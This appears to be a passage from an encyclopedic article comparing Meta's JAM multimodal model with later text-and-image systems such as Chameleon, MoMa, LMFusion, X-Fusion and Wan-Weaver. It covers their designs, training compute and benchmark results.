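The abstract also calls JAM "the first model explicitly designed for this purpose", meaning producing high-quality answers in text and images. The claim is hard to defend as worded. GILL came out four months earlier and produced text with generated or retrieved images. Emu, from July 2023, handled text and images in one autoregressive model and used Stable Diffusion to turn its image outputs into pictures. The ICLR version of the JAM paper adds a discussion of Emu but keeps the claim. DreamLLM, a model for free-form sequences of text and images, appeared in the same month and at the same conference as JAM, and neither version of the JAM paper cites it.

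The body of the paper makes the narrower and more plausible claim that JAM was the first to generate coherent interleaved answers "with a focus on instruction tuning". GILL had learned only from captioned images, not from whole illustrated explanations as JAM did.

### How researchers measure such answers now

Free-form answers are hard to score automatically because two good answers to the same question can have different numbers of steps and pictures. ISG-Bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, expects answers to follow a template. Wang and colleagues found that several of its measures tend to fail when answers don't follow the template.

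*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses separate criteria for each question. Its 1,000 questions need both text and images in the answer, so they're close to what JAM was for. They include how-to questions with reference answers from sources such as wikiHow. One is a request for a step-by-step guide to drawing a cartoon cat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the criteria, and people revised them. Gemini then checks each answer against the criteria for its question, and the score is the percentage met. There are 10,417 criteria in total, about half of them for images.

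To check the automatic grading, Li and colleagues had people grade a tenth of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking. The people and Gemini agreed on about 90% of the criteria. Still, GPT-5-Thinking's score on everyday how-to questions ranged from 50.1 to 74.5, depending on which of six models did the grading.

In January 2026, GPT-5-Thinking had the highest overall score, 66.4, while the best open model, Emu3.5, had 49.1. GPT-5-Thinking was weaker on images, meeting 49.1% of the criteria for them compared with 83.8% of those for text. In its guide to drawing a cat, it labelled two pictures as step 5.

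*InterleaveThinker* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro had reached 76.1 by June. The paper's own system, in which one model plans the steps, a second draws them and a third asks for corrections, scored 67.2. A version that used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and checking scored 77.4, but that may be too high because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also UEval's judge. The 67.2 may be too high as well, because Zheng and colleagues used Gemini's scores as rewards to train the model that asks for corrections.

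Planning also helps without further training. *UniWeaver* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) made open models plan the whole answer first and then check each picture. On its own benchmark of 120 tasks, this raised the score of one of those models, BAGEL, from 27.7 to 58.9. JAM has no such planning step and decides where to put a picture only when it reaches that point in the text.

The *IntReal* benchmark of October 2026 covers 600 travel plans, encyclopedia articles, tutorials and stories. It has seven measures, two for text and five for images. Google's Nano Banana 2 came first with an average of 84.8, and the tuned SenseNova-U1 was the best open model with 73.8. That gap comes entirely from the text measures, as SenseNova-U1 averaged higher on the image measures, with 83.7 against 81.1.

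None of these comparisons includes JAM. Neither version of its paper announces a release of its weights, which outside researchers would need to run it. Its limit of 4,096 tokens per sequence would also be a problem. The *IntReal* team left out two open models because their sequences were too short for the task. The documents in its dataset have 5.4 images on average, and at 1,024 tokens per image, those images alone would take about 5,500 tokens.

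## After JAM: Chameleon, and the choice between reusing models and starting again

JAM made up for the shortage of text in CM3Leon's training by attaching a language model to CM3Leon. Meta dealt with the same shortage with Chameleon, published in May 2024, by training one new network from scratch on text, code and images together. Meta trained versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens, roughly four times CM3Leon's total.

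### Early fusion

Researchers call this approach early fusion. Text tokens and image codes enter the same transformer at its first layer, and the same weights process both from the first training step. Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *MoMa*, describe an image tokenizer that turns a 512 × 512 pixel picture into 1,024 codes, which share one vocabulary of 65,536 entries with the text tokens. CM3Leon already worked in much the same way, and Lin and colleagues list its forerunner CM3 among early-fusion models. Chameleon added scale and a large amount of ordinary text.

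| | CM3Leon | JAM-Cross | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | new weights | two trained 7B models | new weights |
| Training tokens | 2.4 trillion | about 50 billion, after the parents' 3.8 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 7 billion | 19 billion | 7 or 34 billion |
| Where text and images meet | in every layer of one network | in both parents, and in cross-attention blocks between them | in every layer of one network |
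| Picture size for 1,024 tokens | 256 × 256 | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 |
| Output | images, captions, short answers | text with images | text with images (text only in the released version) |

Chameleon and JAM both generate images by predicting 1,024 image codes one after another. But Chameleon's images have four times as many pixels, so each code represents a patch of 16 × 16 pixels instead of 8 × 8. This allows larger images without longer sequences, but the tokenizer loses more detail.

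Like JAM, Chameleon uses classifier-free guidance, so it makes two predictions for each image code. In *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, Lee, Golden and colleagues (2025) found that Chameleon took an average of 160 seconds to draw a picture and 3 seconds to write a caption on one A100 graphics processor. Software improvements made the models in their study, which also included language and speech models, 3.88 times faster on average.

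Chameleon is a single network with no cross-attention blocks. Lin and colleagues describe its training as next-token prediction and don't mention retrieval or CM3's rearranged sequences.

Chameleon probably did not grow out of JAM, and the two models look more like separate continuations of CM3Leon. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Aghajanyan said when Chameleon came out that the team had trained it five months earlier. That dates the training to around December 2023, only three months after the JAM paper appeared.

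It is hard to tell how much Aghajanyan contributed to Chameleon because the paper's listed author is the "Chameleon Team". The Decoder describes him as one of the researchers involved and reports his view that early-fusion models are the future. He was also one of three joint first authors of *MoMa*, a paper published later in 2024 on reducing the compute that early fusion needs.

### What Meta released

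Chameleon's evaluation, unlike JAM's, included a comparison by people. The Decoder reported that they preferred the 34B model's answers to those of Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V on open-ended questions that mixed text and images. On text alone, the model performed about as well as Mixtral 8x7B, a strong open language model of the time.

VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model* suggested that Chameleon could become an open alternative to private models if Meta released the weights. On 18 June 2024, Meta (2024) released both sizes under a research-only licence. The released models accept text and pictures but answer only in text, so they lack the ability Chameleon shared with JAM to answer in text and pictures. Meta withheld the image generation model and wrote that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but that "risks remain".

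### The case for starting again

The main argument for early fusion is that shared weights can learn from text and images at once. In a 2023 scaling study, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that in a large enough model, learning from each kind of data would improve learning from the other. JAM's two parent models were trained almost entirely separately, so they had little opportunity to benefit from this.

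A single network can also take less computation to run. Suppose JAM's parent models have already been trained, so that only the later training counts. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the continued pretraining of JAM-Cross took about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Training a 7B Chameleon on 10 trillion tokens takes about $4.2 \times 10^{23}$, or 74 times as many. But generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and JAM-Cross has 12 billion more weights. The extra computation would cancel its training advantage after about 17 trillion generated tokens, or some 8 billion pictures at 2,048 predictions each. No research group will generate that many, but a company with billions of users could.

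Chameleon learned to generate images and still performed reasonably well on text. *X-Fusion* (Mo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7B version scored 52.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 45.3% for Meta's text-only Llama 2 of the same size. But Chameleon's training covered five times as many tokens, so the scores don't show whether training on images helped or hurt its performance on text.

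MoMa gives better evidence, and it suggests that sharing every weight is wasteful. Lin and colleagues kept Chameleon's design, including attention weights shared by all tokens, but replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with eight parallel ones, called experts, four for text and four for images. A routing function scores each token for each of the four experts of its type, and each expert processes the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens of that type. The network has 7.1 billion parameters but uses only as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 1.4 billion.

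In training runs of 1 trillion tokens, this model needed 3.7 times less compute than the ordinary one to reach the same loss:

| Experts | Overall saving | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four for text, four for images | 3.7× | 2.6× | 5.2× |
| Eight open to both kinds | 3.0× | 3.0× | 2.8× |

Separating the experts almost doubled the saving on images and slightly reduced the saving on text, which had four experts instead of eight. Even a version with one text expert and one image expert came close to the image loss of the version with eight mixed experts. At this size, text and images seem to interfere with each other when they share feed-forward weights.

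The saving in training time is smaller, probably nearer 3.1 times, because the separated experts processed 17% fewer tokens per second in a speed test on a smaller model. The training loss also makes the model look slightly better than it is, because each expert selects its tokens by comparing a whole batch, including tokens later in the sequence, which aren't available during generation. Lin and colleagues therefore trained extra routers for generation that route each token without comparing it with others. With these, the model still beat the ordinary one on new data. Its perplexity on MS-COCO images, given their captions, was 392.5, against 458.3, and its average on eight tests of common sense was 54.2%, against 52.4%. (JAM-Cross's 147.6 on MS-COCO isn't comparable, because the image tokenizer was different.) Lin and colleagues did not score any generated pictures, because they considered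 the models too undertrained.

Even here, some reuse helped. In one variant, Lin and colleagues trained a single expert for each kind of token for 10,000 steps, then used copies of it to start the full set. This reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 1.2, compared with 1.16 when the first stage lasted 20,000 steps. They suggest that experts copied too late have trouble specializing.

### The case for reuse

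The argument for reuse is that good language models already exist and are expensive to train. Llama-3, Meta's open language model from 2024, was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text. The difficulty is adding images without weakening the model's existing abilities.

In *LMFusion*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2025) first continued training all of Llama-3 8B's weights on text and captioned images. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell by 15% at first, then recovered to 7% below the original. Using a lower learning rate for the language weights reduced the gap to 2%, but the model then learned less about images.

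Their solution was to freeze the text weights and give images their own. Each layer of LMFusion has two sets of attention and feed-forward matrices, both copied from Llama-3. Text tokens pass through the frozen set and image tokens through the other, which training adjusts. The two kinds meet only when attention compares queries with keys. For a text token, with $[\,\cdot\, ; \,\cdot\,]$ for joining two lists and $M$ for the mask that hides later tokens,

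$$h_{txt} = O_{txt}\,\text{Softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{txt}\,[K_{img}\,;K_{txt}]^T + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{img}\,;V_{txt}]$$

Image tokens use the same formula, with the image matrices for the query and output. LMFusion passes information between its halves inside each layer's existing attention, whereas JAM-Cross needed extra blocks to do this. LMFusion has twice as many parameters as Llama-3, but each token uses only half of them.

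LMFusion also draws differently. It uses diffusion, in which the model learns to remove noise from a picture. During training, a program mixes the picture's encoded form $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls and less of the picture remains. The model has to predict the noise $\epsilon$. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time from all 256 patches at once. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the noise-prediction loss and the usual text loss.

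Shi and colleagues compared LMFusion with Transfusion, which Meta researchers had trained from scratch. Transfusion has the same design but with shared weights. Both models used the same collection of captioned images. CIDEr measures how well generated captions match human ones, and higher scores are better.

| | Transfusion | LMFusion, half the compute | LMFusion, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
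| HellaSwag | 51.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Captions (CIDEr) | 32.0 | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| FID without guidance | 14.4 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| FID with guidance | 8.70 | 8.75 | 8.61 |

LMFusion reports 20% better image understanding and 3.6% better image generation than Transfusion, with half the compute. The gain in understanding covers only captioning, and the gain in generation holds only without guidance, a setting that produces worse images. With guidance, LMFusion scores very slightly lower than Transfusion, so a fair reading is that the two generate images equally well.

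LMFusion used half as much compute as Transfusion because it trained only on captioned images, which made up half of Transfusion's training data. The other half was text, which LMFusion skipped because its text weights were frozen. The compute figure leaves out Llama-3's own training, which used about 60 times as much text as Transfusion's. Leaving it out makes sense for anyone who can download Llama-3, but it means the result doesn't show that reuse is more efficient overall. Freezing also means that LMFusion's text scores are exactly Llama-3's, and that its language weights can't benefit from pictures as they are meant to in early fusion.

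Image quality is another reason later systems moved away from predicting image tokens, the method JAM and Chameleon use. Shi and colleagues list an FID (lower is better) of 26.7 for Chameleon and 8.7 for Transfusion. CM3Leon had scored 10.82 without retrieval, though with the best of eight images selected. Token prediction can do better than Chameleon did, since Emu3, a later model that also uses it, scores 12.8 in the same list.

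### Two towers

In X-Fusion, Mo and colleagues kept LMFusion's main idea but separated the text and image halves further. One tower is a frozen Llama-3 model, and the other is a trainable copy that handles images. The image tower computes its own keys and values from the text, whereas LMFusion's image tokens use the ones that the frozen text weights produce.

This improved image generation. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, X-Fusion reached an FID of 14.20 (lower is better), against 20.22 for a design similar to LMFusion. The two designs' captions were about equally good. A single model with no separation had an FID of 19.10, and its MMLU score fell from 32.2% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing.

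The version of X-Fusion closest to JAM-Cross adds an optional step called X-Fuse. Text tokens then pass fully through both towers, and the model adds the two results with learned weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\alpha\,h_{txt\text{-}txt} + \beta\,h_{txt\text{-}img}$$

Image tokens can do the same. This improved both drawing and captions but, as in JAM-Cross, it takes more computation. It also weakens the guarantee that freezing provides, because text now depends partly on weights that training has changed.

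Mo and colleagues then replaced the image tower with an image generator that Adobe had already trained. Like JAM, this joined a trained language model to a trained image generator. The two models had different dimensions, so the researchers added linear layers to convert between them. They trained the combination for 50,000 steps, which at their usual batch size is about 40 billion tokens, close to JAM's 50 billion. It generated better images than the version whose image tower had started as a copy of the language model, and understood images about equally well.

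X-Fusion's experiments also showed a benefit from joint training, but only for drawing. With the amount of training on drawing held constant, adding training on describing pictures improved the drawings. Training on drawing did not improve the descriptions.

### Planning in words

Xing, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the two halves of their model, *Wan-Weaver*, at different times: a planner and a visualizer. The planner started as Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter language model that can also read images. It writes the text, decides where a picture should go and describes that picture in detail. The visualizer then draws the picture by diffusion.

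JAM learned to illustrate its answers by training on real wikiHow articles. Wan-Weaver's planner was trained on about 36 billion tokens of synthetic articles, with a written description in place of each picture. Its visualizer was trained separately, on captioned pictures and sets of related pictures, while the planner stayed frozen. Learning was less stable when Xing and colleagues trained both halves of a smaller version together.

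A description alone can't include everything in the conversation, a weakness it shares with GILL's translated captions. A final training stage therefore teaches the visualizer to use both the description and the planner's internal features from around it. The visualizer also receives earlier pictures, so that a person or object can keep the same appearance.

On OpenING, a benchmark for illustrated answers, Wan-Weaver scored 8.67 out of 10 and Google's Nano Banana scored 8.85. GPT-4o connected to a separate image generator, DALL-E 3, scored 8.20, while the best earlier open model that produced both text and images itself scored 5.84. A simple combination of two strong models can therefore beat a weaker model that is much more closely integrated, so it matters that JAM was not compared with such a combination.

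Wan-Weaver reused an existing model only for its language half. No public image generator fitted the design, so Xing and colleagues trained the visualizer from scratch on 9.6 trillion tokens, almost as many as Chameleon used in all of its training. Aiello and colleagues avoided training from scratch because Meta happened to have two models with the same dimensions.

### How the later designs differ from JAM-Cross

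| | JAM-Cross | LMFusion | X-Fusion | Wan-Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image half starts as | CM3Leon | copy of Llama-3 | copy of Llama-3, or a trained image generator | new weights |
| Frozen | nothing | text half | text half | text half, while the image half trains |
| Every token passes fully through both halves | yes | no | only with X-Fuse | no |
| Pictures come from | predicted tokens | diffusion | diffusion | diffusion |

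The resemblance to JAM doesn't show that JAM influenced these designs. None of the papers on MoMa, LMFusion, X-Fusion and Wan-Weaver cites JAM, although LMFusion and X-Fusion cite CM3Leon. The omission is most noticeable in LMFusion (Shi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), because its last author, Lili Yu, was the second author of JAM. LMFusion's stated starting points are Transfusion and earlier networks with separate weights for text and images.
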